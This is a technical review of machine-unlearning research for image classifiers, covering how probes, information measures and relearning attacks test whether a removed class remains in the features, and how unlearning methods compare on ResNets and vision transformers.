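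Two findings support this explanation. Cai and colleagues' probe recovered 75.50% of the removed classes from a retrained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, but only 4.61% from a network with random weights, so the useful features come from training on other classes. When Gao and colleagues removed two whole groups of related animals or objects from CIFAR-100, ten classes in total, the probe's accuracy on the retrained network was 60.94%. That network had not trained on the classes most closely related to each removed class either, though the probe also had more unfamiliar classes to tell apart.

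The part of a probe's score that a retrained network shares would have been there if nobody had ever trained on the class. Only the excess can be a trace of that training. The table gives the retrained network's score in Gao and colleagues' experiments, then the difference from it in percentage points:

| Network | CIFAR-10, 1 class | CIFAR-100, 1 class | CIFAR-100, 10 classes | Tiny ImageNet, 20 classes |
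|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained (%) | 77.4 | 85.2 | 60.9 | 30.4 |
| Original | +16.7 | −10.2 | +15.0 | +35.7 |
| Random relabelling | +15.1 | −6.2 | +11.1 | +27.5 |
| SalUn | +15.2 | −7.4 | +11.7 | +26.2 |
| UNSIR | +7.9 | −11.6 | +6.7 | +30.7 |
| SCRUB | −2.6 | −12.8 | +6.0 | +26.5 |
| Gradient ascent with retain training | −10.3 | −18.0 | +1.4 | +24.3 |

On Tiny ImageNet, every method leaves most of the original network's excess in place. In the CIFAR-100 column for one class, all the unlearned networks score below the retrained one, but so does the original network, from which nothing was removed. A negative excess in that column therefore cannot be evidence of erasure.

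The original network probably scores low because the probe is fitted to tightly clustered images and tested on more scattered ones. Training pulls a network's training images into tighter clusters than its test images. The retrained network never trained on the forget class, so the images of that class used to fit the probe are as scattered as those used to test it. Its probe may also favour the forget class at the expense of the others. On CIFAR-10, the retrained network's accuracy on the retain classes was 94.74% with its own head and 90.49% with the probe.

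### The reference moves with the protocol

Habbati and colleagues' retrained networks scored higher in the mask experiment, about 92% on CIFAR-10 and 87% on CIFAR-100, with the same architecture and the same kind of probe. But those networks were trained for only 40 epochs, while Gao and colleagues allowed up to 300 and stopped early only after 50 epochs without improvement. Longer training makes the features collapse further, which removes distinctions that the retain classes don't need, including some that would have helped separate the missing class. That would explain the gap on CIFAR-10. The smaller gap on CIFAR-100 could also come from the choice of classes, since Gao and colleagues tested five and Habbati and colleagues tested ten.

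Other protocols give much lower scores. In *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric for Strong Unlearning*, Jeon, Jeung and colleagues (2024) trained a new head on a random 2% of the CIFAR-10 training images.

| Study | Training of the new head | Forget class recovered from retrained networks, CIFAR-10 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Habbati and colleagues | All classes | 91.8 |
| Gao and colleagues | Full training set | 77.4 |
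| Yong and colleagues | Full training set, ten epochs at a low learning rate | 45.1 |
| Jeon and colleagues | 2% of the training set | at most 41 |

Yong and colleagues may have stopped training their probe too early. The retain classes already formed clear clusters, which a probe learns quickly, but a scattered class takes longer to learn. In Jeon and colleagues' test, the heads on networks unlearned with SalUn, random relabelling and Bad Teacher scored above 82%, so a small training set separated these networks from the retrained one more sharply than a large training set did in Gao and colleagues' test.

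An unlearned network's score therefore needs to be compared with a retrained network's score under the same protocol. SalUn's score of 92.57% is 15 percentage points above that of the retrained networks of Gao and colleagues, but less than one point above that of the retrained networks of Habbati and colleagues.

### The Information Difference Index

An auditor with access to the inside of the network can also look below the last feature vector. Jeon and colleagues label each image $Y = 1$ if it belongs to the forget set and $Y = 0$ otherwise. At each layer $\ell$ they estimate the mutual information $I(Z_\ell; Y)$, which measures how much the features $Z_\ell$ reveal about this label. The Information Difference Index (IDI) compares the unlearned network (u) with the original (o) and the retrained one (r):

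$$\mathrm{IDI} = \frac{\sum_{\ell}\big(I(Z^{u}_\ell;Y)-I(Z^{r}_\ell;Y)\big)}{\sum_{\ell}\big(I(Z^{o}_\ell;Y)-I(Z^{r}_\ell;Y)\big)}.$$

Suppose the estimates for a network's three blocks are 0.32, 0.31 and 0.30 in the original network, 0.31, 0.28 and 0.20 in the retrained one, and 0.32, 0.30 and 0.25 in the unlearned one. The original network's estimates exceed the retrained network's by 0.01 + 0.03 + 0.10 = 0.14, and the unlearned network's exceed them by 0.01 + 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.08. The index is 0.08/0.14, or 0.57, so 57% of the extra information remains. A negative index means the unlearned network reveals less than the retrained one.

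To estimate the information at one layer, Jeon and colleagues freeze the network up to that layer and train a fresh copy of all the layers above it. The copy $f$ turns an image's features into a vector, and $g$ gives each of the two labels a vector of its own. Training maximises

$$\frac1B\sum_{i=1}^{B}\log\frac{\exp\big(f(z_i)\cdot g(y_i)\big)}{\frac1B\sum_{j=1}^{B}\exp\big(f(z_i)\cdot g(y_j)\big)}$$

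over batches of $B$ images, which rewards $f$ for matching each image to its own label. The result is a lower bound on the mutual information. Unlike a linear probe, this readout can find information in any form that the upper layers could use. In practice, Jeon and colleagues measure at the end of each block of a ResNet or vision transformer rather than at every layer.

The index mostly reflects the late blocks. For the first block, the fresh copy is almost a whole new network and could learn to recognise the class from any reasonable set of edges and colours, so the original, unlearned and retrained networks should all score about the same there.

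The table shows the index after one CIFAR-10 class was removed from a ResNet-18 and five ImageNet classes were removed from a ResNet-50. Test accuracy is for the retain classes. COLA is Jeon and colleagues' own method, which tightens the retain clusters until the forget images fall into them.

| Method | CIFAR-10: test accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10: IDI | ImageNet: test accuracy (%) | ImageNet: IDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
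| Retrained | 95.64 | 0 | 75.88 | 0 |
| SalUn | 95.42 | 0.936 | 75.54 | 0.343 |
| Random relabelling | 95.66 | 0.830 | 75.23 | 1.002 |
| SCRUB | 95.37 | −0.056 | 76.51 | 0.517 |
| Last 5 layers retrained | 95.25 | 0.528 | 71.22 | 0.183 |
| Last 10 layers retrained | 93.61 | −0.349 | 65.78 | −0.051 |
| COLA | 95.36 | 0.010 | 76.15 | 0.040 |

On CIFAR-10, SalUn keeps 94% of the original network's extra information and SCRUB keeps none, but on ImageNet SCRUB keeps more than SalUn. A method's score on one dataset is therefore not a reliable predictor of its score on another. Partial retraining tests whether a class can be removed locally. Retraining the last five layers of the ResNet-18 from scratch left about half the extra information. Retraining the last ten removed all of it, but those layers hold more than nine tenths of the network's weights, so this is hardly a local change. It also lowered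 test accuracy by 2 points on CIFAR-10 and 10 points on ImageNet.

### Mapping the features back

Jung and colleagues use the original network in another way. Their feature-mapping recovery fits a matrix $A$ that turns the unlearned features $\phi_u$ back into the original ones $\phi_o$,

$$A = \arg\min_A \sum_{x\in C}\lVert A\,\phi_u(x)-\phi_o(x)\rVert^2,$$

and then applies the original head to $A\phi_u(x)$. The calibration set $C$ is small and contains no images from the forget set. Jung and colleagues applied this to 14 unlearning methods on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and forget accuracy came back to within 5 to 15% of the original network's. They conclude that these methods only distort the features in a way that a linear map can reverse. The exception was their own One-Point Contraction.

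Neural collapse may explain why a map fitted without forget images works on them. Under neural collapse, the forget mean depends on the retain means, so a linear map that restores all the retain means also determines where a point in the forget class's old position goes.

Anyone with the original network can already recognise the class, so the recovery is useful as a diagnosis rather than an attack. Like a probe, it needs a reference for comparison, because a retrained network's general features might also map fairly well onto the original ones.

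### Relearning without any images

*Source-Free Class Relearning* (Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri, 2026) gives the auditor only the unlearned network and the name of the removed class. The audit draws random vectors from a standard Gaussian and passes them to the head as if they were features. For each retained class, it collects a large pool of vectors that the head assigns to that class. It keeps the label on the vectors with the highest confidence and relabels those with the lowest confidence as the removed class. It then retrains the head on both groups.

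This can work even though the random vectors look nothing like real features. If $\mu_S$ is the mean of the vectors relabelled as the forget class and $\mu_E$ is the mean feature vector of real forget images, one gradient step on these vectors changes the forget class's average lead over retain class $j$ by

$$\eta\,(\mu_S\cdot\mu_E + r_j),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $r_j$ is a correction that is small when the head gives similar probabilities to both classes. The step therefore helps if the two means point in roughly the same direction. The result covers a single step, and the auditor can't check the condition without real images.

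For comparison, Dehghani and colleagues also ran an existing attack that builds the forget class's row in the head from five real images. The table gives average forget accuracy after each attack on a ResNet-18:

| Network | CIFAR-10: no images (%) | CIFAR-10: five images (%) | CIFAR-100: no images (%) | CIFAR-100: five images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 32.7 | 10.5 | 46.7 | 39.6 |
| SCRUB | 33.2 | 1.4 | 75.0 | 47.2 |
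| SalUn | 80.9 | 44.4 | 35.7 | 41.1 |
| DELETE | 95.2 | 75.9 | 61.4 | 55.0 |
| Bad Teacher | 96.2 | 70.9 | 97.1 | 88.3 |

DELETE is a distillation method whose teacher is the original network with the forget class masked. On CIFAR-10, the attack raised DELETE's forget accuracy from 0% to 95% without using any photographs.

The Relearning Score sums up an attack in one number. If $R_f$ is the rise in forget accuracy and $R_r$ is 1 minus the fall in retain accuracy, both as fractions, the score is their harmonic mean:

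$$RS = \frac{2R_rR_f}{R_r+R_f}.$$

On CIFAR-10, DELETE's average score is 0.96 and the retrained network's is 0.49, so the excess calculated from the averages is 0.47. Dehghani and colleagues report the largest excess over the forget classes, which is 0.75 for DELETE. The maximum suits a worst-case audit, but it can also make chance differences look like traces of the removed class. SCRUB's largest excess on CIFAR-10 is 0.12, even though its average forget accuracy after the attack is almost the same as the retrained network's.

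The audit also recovers the forget class from the retrained network, which suggests that it detects unfamiliar images in general. It assigns the forget class all the regions where the head has low confidence, and so trains the head to give that label to any unfamiliar image. Dehghani and colleagues find that forget images get lower confidence than correctly classified retain images. A head that labelled every unfamiliar image "airplane" would therefore recover many airplanes, even if the features didn't identify airplanes in particular. Testing the head on images from classes outside the dataset would show whether it labels those "airplane" too.

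Failure to recover a class is weak evidence that it was removed. After DELETE removed five CIFAR-100 classes together, the audit without images recovered 0%, while the attack with real images recovered 39%. Dehghani and colleagues themselves warn that a class that is not recovered may still be in the network.

### Where the measures disagree

Yong and colleagues applied several measures to the same CIFAR-10 networks. They used ten retrained networks as references instead of one, because two retrained networks also differ from each other. For the last column, they fine-tuned each network on five forget images until it recognised at least 90% of the forget class's test images.

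| Network | Probe on the forget class (%) | CKA with retrained, forget images | Relearning from five images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.2 | 0.58 | not applicable |
| Retrained | 45.1 | 0.80 | 7 of 10 networks, 44–48 epochs |
| SCRUB | 46.0 | 0.52 | 3 of 3 runs, 4–5 epochs |
| Selective Synaptic Dampening | 70.2 | 0.60 | 3 of 3 runs, 25–35 epochs |
| POUR-D | 70.2 | 0.63 | 2 of 3 runs, 15–16 epochs |
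| Amnesiac | 74.7 | 0.09 | none of 3 runs |
| POUR-P | 83.4 | 0.63 | not reported |

SCRUB's probe result is almost identical to the retrained network's, but by CKA, SCRUB is less similar to the retrained network than the original network is. POUR-P has one of the highest CKA values, yet the probe detects the class most easily there. The probe also detects the class well after Amnesiac (apparently a form of random relabelling here), but the network never relearns it from five images. SCRUB relearns the class fastest, but its accuracy on every other class is then 0%, so it has probably started classifying every image as an airplane. Selective Synaptic Dampening is a more convincing case of fast relearning. It relearned the class sooner than the retrained networks and still classified about 80% of the other test images correctly, while the retrained networks classified 36% to 58% of them correctly.

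The measures disagree because they depend on different properties of the network. CKA over forget images compares how those images are arranged relative to one another. A probe also depends on where the other classes lie, and relearning depends on how easily gradient steps can change the whole network.

A probe and a nearest-class-mean classifier can give opposite results on the same features. In Gao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, the network unlearned by gradient ascent with retain training scored 10 points below the retrained network on the probe, but 5 points above it on nearest-class-mean accuracy (52.00% versus 47.06%).

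None of the seven unlearning methods that Yong and colleagues tested passes their calibration. CKA between pairs of retrained networks ranged from 0.78 to 0.84 on forget images, and every unlearned network fell outside that range. They treat only a failure as informative, because a network inside the range could still differ from the retrained ones in ways that CKA doesn't detect. The range may also be too narrow. Their CIFAR-10 networks started from weights pretrained on CIFAR-100, and if all ten retrained networks shared the same starting weights, they would be more alike than independently trained networks.

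### Passing an audit without erasing anything

Jeon and colleagues designed an update, head distillation, to pass output audits. It freezes the backbone and trains only the head to match the original network's outputs with the forget class masked. On CIFAR-10 this took 6.2 seconds. The resulting network made no correct predictions for the forget class, did better than five real unlearning methods against a membership inference attack, and came second in how closely its outputs matched a retrained network's. Its IDI is exactly 1 because its features are unchanged.

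Even a perfect match with the retrained network's outputs would prove nothing about the features. Yong and colleagues show this by taking a vector $z_0$ that the head ignores, so that $Wz_0 = 0$, and adding it to the features of every forget image:

$$W(\phi(x)+z_0) = W\phi(x).$$

All predictions stay the same, but a linear probe can now identify the forget class along the direction $z_0$. CKA computed over forget images alone does not detect this change, because it subtracts the average first, which removes $z_0$. The score would be a perfect 1 even though the forget class had become easier to find.

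A linear probe can also miss class information that remains in the features. LEACE edits features so that all classes have the same mean, which leaves little information that a linear classifier can use. In Cai and colleagues' tests, a linear probe recovered 22.8% of the removed classes after LEACE, but a small nonlinear network recovered 71.0%.

The IDI adds up differences over blocks, so an update that leaves too much information in one block and removes too much from another can score 0. The audit without images uses random vectors, so its result may depend on the scale of the features. For example, multiplying a channel by ten in the backbone and dividing its weights in the head by ten changes no prediction and loses no information, but the random vectors then land in a different part of the feature space, which may change the audit's result. An owner who knows which audit will be used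 could exploit any of these weaknesses.

### Matching a retrained network or making the class unrecognisable

The retrained network's score leads to two standards of removal. Under the first, the unlearned network must match a network retrained without the class. Under the second, it must be impossible to train a new classifier that recognises the class. Even retraining fails the second standard, and more accurate networks fail it by a wider margin. Across Cai and colleagues' 21 combinations of network, dataset and number of removed classes, a linear probe recovered 78.4% of the removed classes from retrained networks and 80.1% from the originals.

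Matching a retrained network is the right goal when the complaint is about the data. If images were wrong, poisoned or used without permission, the owner wants to undo their effect on the network, and a network retrained without them shows what the result should look like. The complaint doesn't cover features learned from other images. The shop that drops a product doesn't need to meet either standard.

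A person who objects to being recognised needs the stricter standard. Cai and colleagues tested ArcFace, a face-recognition backbone, on photographs of 100 people. A new probe recognised the removed person in 98.9% of images, both before removal and after retraining. The backbone was kept frozen, so retraining changed only the head. The unlearned network therefore matches its reference perfectly, but a probe can still recognise the person.

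The main drawback of matching is that it requires retraining a reference network, and Yong and colleagues trained ten for their calibration. Jeon and colleagues suggest using another unlearned network as the reference when no retrained one exists, but an index of 0 then no longer means complete removal. Owners of large networks will probably have to test their method on small ones, though SCRUB's scores on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet make it doubtful that the result will carry over.

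Meeting the stricter standard can harm the network's other abilities, because the features that identify the class are also useful for related classes and future tasks. Even in the best results with the class-mean head, accuracy on the other classes fell somewhat, and a probe could still recover part of the removed class.

### Moving a class onto the others

ERASE, Cai and colleagues' method, aims at the stricter standard for a company that keeps its network private and releases only feature vectors. It changes no weights. When the network recognises an image as belonging to a forget class, ERASE picks a retain class $k$ at random and moves the feature vector $z$ into that class's region:

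$$u = \theta_k + \Gamma_c\,(z-\mu_c).$$

Here $\mu_c$ is the forget class's mean, $\theta_k$ is the estimated mean of the retain class, and the matrix $\Gamma_c$ rescales the spread of the forget images to match the target's. If the forget class has twice the target's standard deviation in some direction, $\Gamma_c$ halves the offsets in that direction. Before the move, ERASE deletes every direction that doesn't affect the head's output. Afterwards, it pushes the vector along $w_k$ until the head assigns it to class $k$ with high confidence.

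Spreading a class over many others makes it hard to recover. Let $\pi$ be the share of the forget class's images that go to class $k$, $Q$ the distribution of their features after the move, and $P$ the distribution of real class-$k$ features. With classes of equal size, even the best possible classifier recognises at most a fraction

$$\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\Vert\,P)}{\pi-1-\log\pi}$$

of these images, where KL is a measure of how far $Q$ differs from $P$. With 99 retain classes and a KL of 0.1, the limit is 2.8%. With nine it is 7.6%, because each region then receives a larger share of forget images for the classifier to find.

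Cai and colleagues call a class unrecognisable if new probes can't identify it. They also define a stronger condition, undetectable, which requires that a classifier can't distinguish the class's edited features from those of the retain classes. ERASE estimates the retain classes' positions and shapes from the head and a few stored averages, without retain images. A variant, ERASE-M, uses the mean and covariance of every class, which the company must have stored before the deletion request. Both kept linear-probe recovery near zero, with ERASE-M averaging 0.04%. But after the removal of 20 CIFAR-100 classes, a detector scored 90.4% with ERASE and 50.4% with ERASE-M, where 50% is chance.

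The edit barely reduces accuracy on the retain classes, takes milliseconds per image and preserves most of the features' usefulness for new tasks. It no longer protects the removed class if the weights leak, because the backbone is unchanged. ERASE also has to recognise a removed class in order to hide it. If someone asked a face service using ERASE to delete them, the service would still identify them in every new photograph, and would keep the mean and spread of their features for as long as it ran.

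## The same unlearning methods on convolutional and transformer backbones

Researchers developed most unlearning methods on ResNets, and a method that works on a ResNet may behave differently on a transformer. Cho, Park and Hockenmaier (2024) published the first baseline study of this question, *ViT-MUL*. They trained ResNet-18, ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14 to guess people's age group from photographs, then made each network forget particular people. To measure forgetting, they used an attack that tries to tell forgotten photographs from unseen ones, and calculated how far its accuracy was from 50%. Fine-tuning on the remaining photographs reduced this distance from 12.6 to 2.0 points in ViT-B/16, but only from 21.4 to 19.9 in ResNet-18.

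Fine-tuning only the last three layers of ViT-B/16 left a distance of 7.8 points. The distance fell to 4.4 with six layers and 2.4 with nine, while test accuracy stayed at about 65%. Fine-tuning only the last few layers of this transformer therefore led to less forgetting than fine-tuning earlier layers as well.

Another method resets some of the weights before fine-tuning. It worked best with 50% of the weights reset in ResNet-18 but only 10% in ViT-B/16, and Cho and colleagues suggest that transformers have fewer redundant weights. But their transformers came from CLIP, so a reset also erases what CLIP learned from millions of captioned images, which fine-tuning on the 8,525 remaining photographs could hardly restore.

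### A benchmark for vision transformers

Zhao and colleagues tested standard ViT, DINOv2 and Swin transformers. Swin, which limits attention to small windows, also merges patches between stages, so its feature maps shrink with depth as a ResNet's do. The main tests used the small versions, with roughly 20 to 30 million weights, and other tests used models ranging from ViT-Tiny (5.5 million) to Swin-Base (88 million). The datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and the ImageNet validation images.

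The benchmark removes sets of examples, not classes. Each forget set has 3,000 images: the 1,000 that the network seems to have memorised least, 1,000 from the middle and the 1,000 it seems to have memorised most. The main score, ToW (for "tug-of-war"), compares the unlearned network with a retrained one:

$$\mathrm{ToW} = (1-\Delta_f)(1-\Delta_r)(1-\Delta_t).$$

The three $\Delta$ terms are the absolute differences in accuracy on the forget, retain and test images, so a perfect match scores 1. ToW-MIA replaces $\Delta_f$ with the difference in another share, the forget images that a membership inference attack judges not to be training data. For gradient ascent with retain training on ViT-Small and CIFAR-100, the numbers were:

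| Measure | Retrained (%) | Unlearned (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on forget images | 68.8 | 72.7 | 4.0 |
| Accuracy on retain images | 98.1 | 99.6 | 1.6 |
| Accuracy on test images | 69.5 | 71.0 | 1.5 |
| Forget images judged not to be training data | 41.2 | 27.6 | 13.6 |

ToW is 0.960 × 0.984 × 0.985 = 0.931. ToW-MIA is lower, at 0.838, because the attack still classifies more of the forget images as training data than it should.

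### Memorisation and the ranking of methods

Transformers memorise much as ResNets do. Zhao and colleagues found that on CIFAR-100, ViT-Small and Swin-Tiny had distributions of memorisation scores close to ResNet-50's. On CIFAR-10, the transformers memorised somewhat less than ResNet-18, probably because they had already learned most of what the task required during pretraining.

Exact memorisation scores require training many networks, so the benchmark uses two substitutes that need less computation. Confidence is the average probability that the network gave the correct label during training, and its rank correlation with the exact score was between −0.79 and −0.91. Holdout Retraining measures how much a prediction changes after further training on held-out images. Its correlation was weaker, at 0.45 to 0.67, but gradient ascent scored higher with Holdout Retraining than with Confidence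 on all three transformers for CIFAR-100. Because the two substitutes select different forget sets, the images selected by Holdout Retraining may have been easier to forget.

Knowing which images are memorised did help. When Zhao and colleagues applied gradient ascent separately to the low, middle and high groups, ToW on CIFAR-100 rose from 0.888 to 0.931 for ViT-Small and from 0.851 to 0.975 for Swin-Tiny. The table gives ToW and then ToW-MIA for methods applied in this way, with Holdout Retraining:

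| Network | No unlearning | Fine-tuning | Gradient ascent with retain training | SalUn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | not reported | 0.846 / 0.792 | 0.866 / 0.838 | 0.696 / 0.699 |
| ViT-Small | 0.619 / 0.538 | 0.855 / 0.889 | 0.931 / 0.838 | 0.903 / 0.709 |
| Swin-Tiny | 0.670 / 0.586 | 0.822 / 0.839 | 0.975 / 0.902 | 0.870 / 0.751 |
| DINOv2-Small | 0.555 / 0.425 | 0.846 / 0.824 | 0.937 / 0.896 | 0.831 / 0.840 |

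Gradient ascent has the highest ToW on all four networks. SalUn ranks last on ResNet-50 but second on ViT-Small and Swin-Tiny, so a method's rank on a ResNet does not reliably predict its rank on a transformer.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning suits ViT and gradient methods suit Swin, probably because Swin's attention is local. The evidence is mixed. Two datasets, two memorisation measures and two scores give eight comparisons for each network. Fine-tuning beat gradient ascent in three of the eight on ViT-Small and one of the eight on Swin-Tiny, so it did better on ViT-Small but didn't win most comparisons on either network.

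They also write that SalUn struggles to protect transformers against membership inference, but on ViT-Small the attack classified 67% of the forget images as non-training data after SalUn, compared with 41% in the retrained network. SalUn overshoots, making the images look less familiar than images the network has never seen. As with One-Point Contraction, this could reveal which images someone asked to remove.

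The differences between architectures shrink at larger sizes. ViT-Base and Swin-Base are nearly equal in size, and on ImageNet gradient ascent had a ToW of 0.842 on ViT-Base and 0.837 on Swin-Base. Fine-tuning had 0.843 on ViT-Base and 0.808 on Swin-Base. ToW has only two factors on ImageNet because the retain and test images are the same.

Repeated unlearning requests lowered ToW only slightly. Over five successive requests to forget 600 images each, ToW on CIFAR-100 fell from 0.891 to 0.851 for ViT-Small and from 0.906 to 0.870 for Swin-Tiny. In a separate run of ten requests, it fell from 0.947 to 0.923 for ViT-Small and from 0.947 to 0.921 for Swin-Tiny. These declines are small compared with the variation between runs.

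### What carries over to classes

Much of the benchmark does not apply to whole classes. Sorting a forget set by memorisation helps with images the network learned individually, but not with what the images of a class have in common. The method rankings may not hold for whole classes, because a retrained network still recognises most of a forget set scattered across classes but never predicts a removed class.

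The ToW formula works for classes, but a method could score well by forgetting only at the output level. The retrained network's forget accuracy is zero, so the first factor is 1 minus the unlearned network's forget accuracy. Logit masking would score close to 1 without changing any features.

The finding about pretraining does carry over. The retrained transformers started from the same ImageNet weights as the originals. On CIFAR-10, the retrained ViT-Small still classified 94% of one forget set correctly, compared with 50% for ResNet-18. If a transformer saw labelled frogs in pretraining, leaving frogs out of the fine-tuning data does not produce a network that has never seen them.

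### CLUE: removing a class without the other images

Sayyed, Bastian and colleagues, in *CLUE*, removed whole classes from both kinds of network. Their method is for phones and other small devices that no longer hold the retain images. It trains the network to treat a forget image $x$ as something unfamiliar, by minimising

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p_o(x+n)\,\Vert\,p_u(x)\big) + \lambda\sum_k e^{f_k(x)/T}.$$

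Here $p_o$ and $p_u$ are the probabilities from the original network and the new one, which is undergoing unlearning, $n$ is heavy random noise, $f_k$ is the new network's score for class $k$, and $\lambda$ and $T$ are constants. The first term trains the new network to respond to a clear picture of a bird as the original responds to one ruined by noise. The second term lowers all the scores, because unfamiliar images tend to get low scores. The method changes only the 1% of weights with the largest product of weight and forget gradient.

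The average gap in the table is the mean absolute difference from a retrained network across four measures: forget-set accuracy, retain-set accuracy, accuracy on retain-class test images, and a membership inference score.

| Network | Dataset | Accuracy on forget set (%) | Retain accuracy, retrained (%) | Retain accuracy, CLUE (%) | Average gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 10.5 | 90.2 | 89.7 | 6.15 |
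| ViT-Base | CIFAR-10 | 2.0 | 96.9 | 95.9 | 1.63 |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-100 | 3.8 | 62.9 | 54.8 | 8.84 |
| ViT-Base | CIFAR-100 | 0.2 | 85.7 | 80.8 | 3.37 |
| ViT-Large | VGGFace2 (faces) | 3.2 | 89.4 | 76.3 | 7.77 |

On both CIFAR datasets, the gap is about 5 points smaller for the transformer. Sayyed and colleagues attribute this to self-attention and greater capacity, which they say keep classes more separate. The membership score is almost exactly 100 minus the accuracy on the forget set, so the average counts forgetting twice. However, the transformer also comes closer to its retrained reference on the retain set.

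Other methods do not show a consistent advantage for transformers. With birds as the forget class, random relabelling had a gap of 7.9 points on ViT-Base and 14.9 on ResNet-20. *Supplementary Materials for CLUE* reports the opposite order for airplanes, with gaps of 24.3 points on ViT-Base and 12.4 on ResNet-20. The order also reversed for two methods that shift the decision boundary. Influence unlearning, which estimates how the weights would have differed without the forget set, had a gap of about 49 points on ViT-Base for both classes and about 11 on ResNet-20. Sayyed and colleagues tuned every method on birds, so some of the reversals may be due to settings that did not suit airplanes.

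After unlearning, the transformer's attention map for one bird no longer follows the bird's outline, while the maps for an airplane and a frog barely change. This is weak evidence about the inside of the transformer, because the study shows only one picture per class and did not probe the features.

Without the mask, ResNet-20's retain accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 51%. But limiting the update to any 1% of the weights might have helped, because CLUE has no retain images to protect the other classes, and this wasn't tested with a random mask.

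### LetheViT: using attention to forget single images

Transformers also allow methods that a ResNet does not. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LetheViT*, use attention to forget individual images while keeping their class. They find the 5% of patches that get the most attention from the class token and black them out. If $z$ is the current network's output for a forget image, $z^+$ the original network's output for the masked image and $z^-$ its output for the full image, they minimise

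$$-\log\frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(z,z^+)/\tau}}{e^{\mathrm{sim}(z,z^+)/\tau}+e^{\mathrm{sim}(z,z^-)/\tau}},$$

where sim is cosine similarity and $\tau$ is a constant. The network learns to respond as if the details were missing, and then trains on the retain set.

The idea rests on a test with DeiT-T, a very small transformer. Masking 5% of the patches left accuracy at 81%, while a membership inference score fell from 24% to 10%. Tong and colleagues interpret the drop as a loss of memory, but there are reasons to doubt this. They describe running the test on a network retrained without the forget images, so it had no memory of them to lose. In their later results, networks that have forgotten almost nothing have low scores, so the drop may mean that the masked images looked more like training data. Nearly all the figures for masked images are also multiples of 1/128, which suggests that they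 come from a single batch of 128 images.

In the LetheViT paper's own tests on Tiny ImageNet, the method came closest to retraining on all eight transformers. Zhao and colleagues got less favourable results on CIFAR-100, where LetheViT's ToW was almost the same as that of plain fine-tuning (0.808 versus 0.807 on ViT-Small, and 0.773 versus 0.774 on Swin-Tiny). Most of LetheViT's effect there may come from its final training on the retain set.

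LetheViT is unsuitable for removing a class, because it deliberately preserves the features that images of a class share.

### Differences that come with the architecture

The ResNet-20 and ViT-Base models in CLUE's comparison differ in at least four ways. ResNet-20 has about 0.27 million weights and ViT-Base about 86 million. The ResNet was trained from scratch for 182 epochs, while the transformer started from ImageNet weights and was trained for 50. The transformer was also much more accurate before unlearning. Any of these differences could explain the smaller gap.

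Pretraining can distort ToW, even though the score compares each network with its own retrained reference. On CIFAR-10, with the forget set selected by Confidence, the original ViT-Small had a ToW of 0.940 before any unlearning, while the best unlearned ResNet-18 in the benchmark reached 0.920. The transformer's score was already high because its retrained version still recognised nearly all the forget images.

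Tong and colleagues' results suggest how much training matters when the architecture stays the same. ViT-B and DeiT-B have the same layers but were trained differently. On the task of forgetting a tenth of Tiny ImageNet, SalUn's average gap from retraining was 6.1 points on ViT-B and 1.3 on DeiT-B. For fine-tuning, the gaps were 4.6 and 1.5. The order reversed for the smallest versions, where SalUn's gap was 2.6 points on ViT-T and 4.2 on DeiT-T. These differences are about as large as the one Sayyed and colleagues attribute to attention.

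Starting accuracy also varies widely between studies. Hatami and colleagues tested DAMP on three architectures, and their vision transformer had 74% retain accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with about 97% for the one in *CLUE*. A less accurate network separates the classes less well even before unlearning.

Some studies compare backbones of similar size. *Deep Unlearn* (2024) compares ResNet-18 with TinyViT, each with about 11 million weights, but TinyViT starts with convolutional layers, so it is not a purely transformer backbone. *Are We Truly Forgetting?* (Kim, Cha and Kim, 2025) comes closer to a fair test of class unlearning. It removes 100 or more ImageNet classes from ResNet-50, ConvNeXt-T and Swin-T, which have between 25 and 29 million weights. On ResNet-50, every unlearned network's features were more similar to the original's than to the retrained network's, and the other two backbones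 showed similar trends. Unlearning can therefore leave the features largely intact on more than one architecture.

Linear probes give a similar result for a standard ViT. After Dehghani and colleagues removed single Tiny ImageNet classes from ViT-B/16, probes still recognised 76% to 100% of the removed class's test images. Features from pretraining may account for much of this accuracy.

### Measuring both kinds of network layer by layer

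No study yet isolates how architecture affects the information about a forgotten class that remains at each depth after unlearning. Jeon and colleagues come closest. They estimated this information at every block of ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and a ViT, and reported similar patterns in all three. But on CIFAR they trained the ResNets from scratch for 300 epochs, while they fine-tuned the ViT for three epochs after pretraining on ImageNet-21K, a much larger dataset. Their method also requires training a readout on each block's output. For an early ViT block, this means training most of a transformer from scratch, so a low estimate could reflect a poorly trained readout.

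The other layer-by-layer results cover only transformers. Zhao and colleagues used CKA on ViT-Small and Swin-Tiny and found that early layers hardly changed in either unlearning or retraining. The changes were concentrated near the end of ViT and more spread out across the stages of Swin. Unlearning did not always bring a network closer to the retrained one. Some of the stability in early layers is expected, because the retrained networks started from the same pretrained weights.

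*Do Vision Models Truly Forget?* (2026) covers ResNet-18 when several parties hold different parts of the data. On CIFAR-10, the removed class was easier to recover after fine-tuning than after retraining, already by 6.3 points in the middle of the network and by 6.9 at the end.

A fair comparison could use ResNet-50, ConvNeXt-T, Swin-T and DeiT-S, which are similar in size. In the first group, each model would train from scratch on the same images with the same augmentation, to about the same accuracy. A second group would be pretrained on data that includes the forget class, and a third on data that leaves out that class and closely related ones. Comparing the groups would separate the effect of pretraining from that of architecture.

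The experimenters would then remove the same classes from both architectures with the same losses, stopping at equal accuracy on the forget class, and fit identical probes at matching depths. To keep the probes comparable, they would average over positions or image tokens, reduce every layer to the same number of features, and probe the class token separately. At each layer, they would measure how much more accurate the probe is on the forget class in the unlearned network than in the retrained one. They would also train a control network without the forget loss to isolate the effect of longer training. Repeating the experiment on several independently trained original networks per architecture would show how much the difference in probe accuracy varies by chance.

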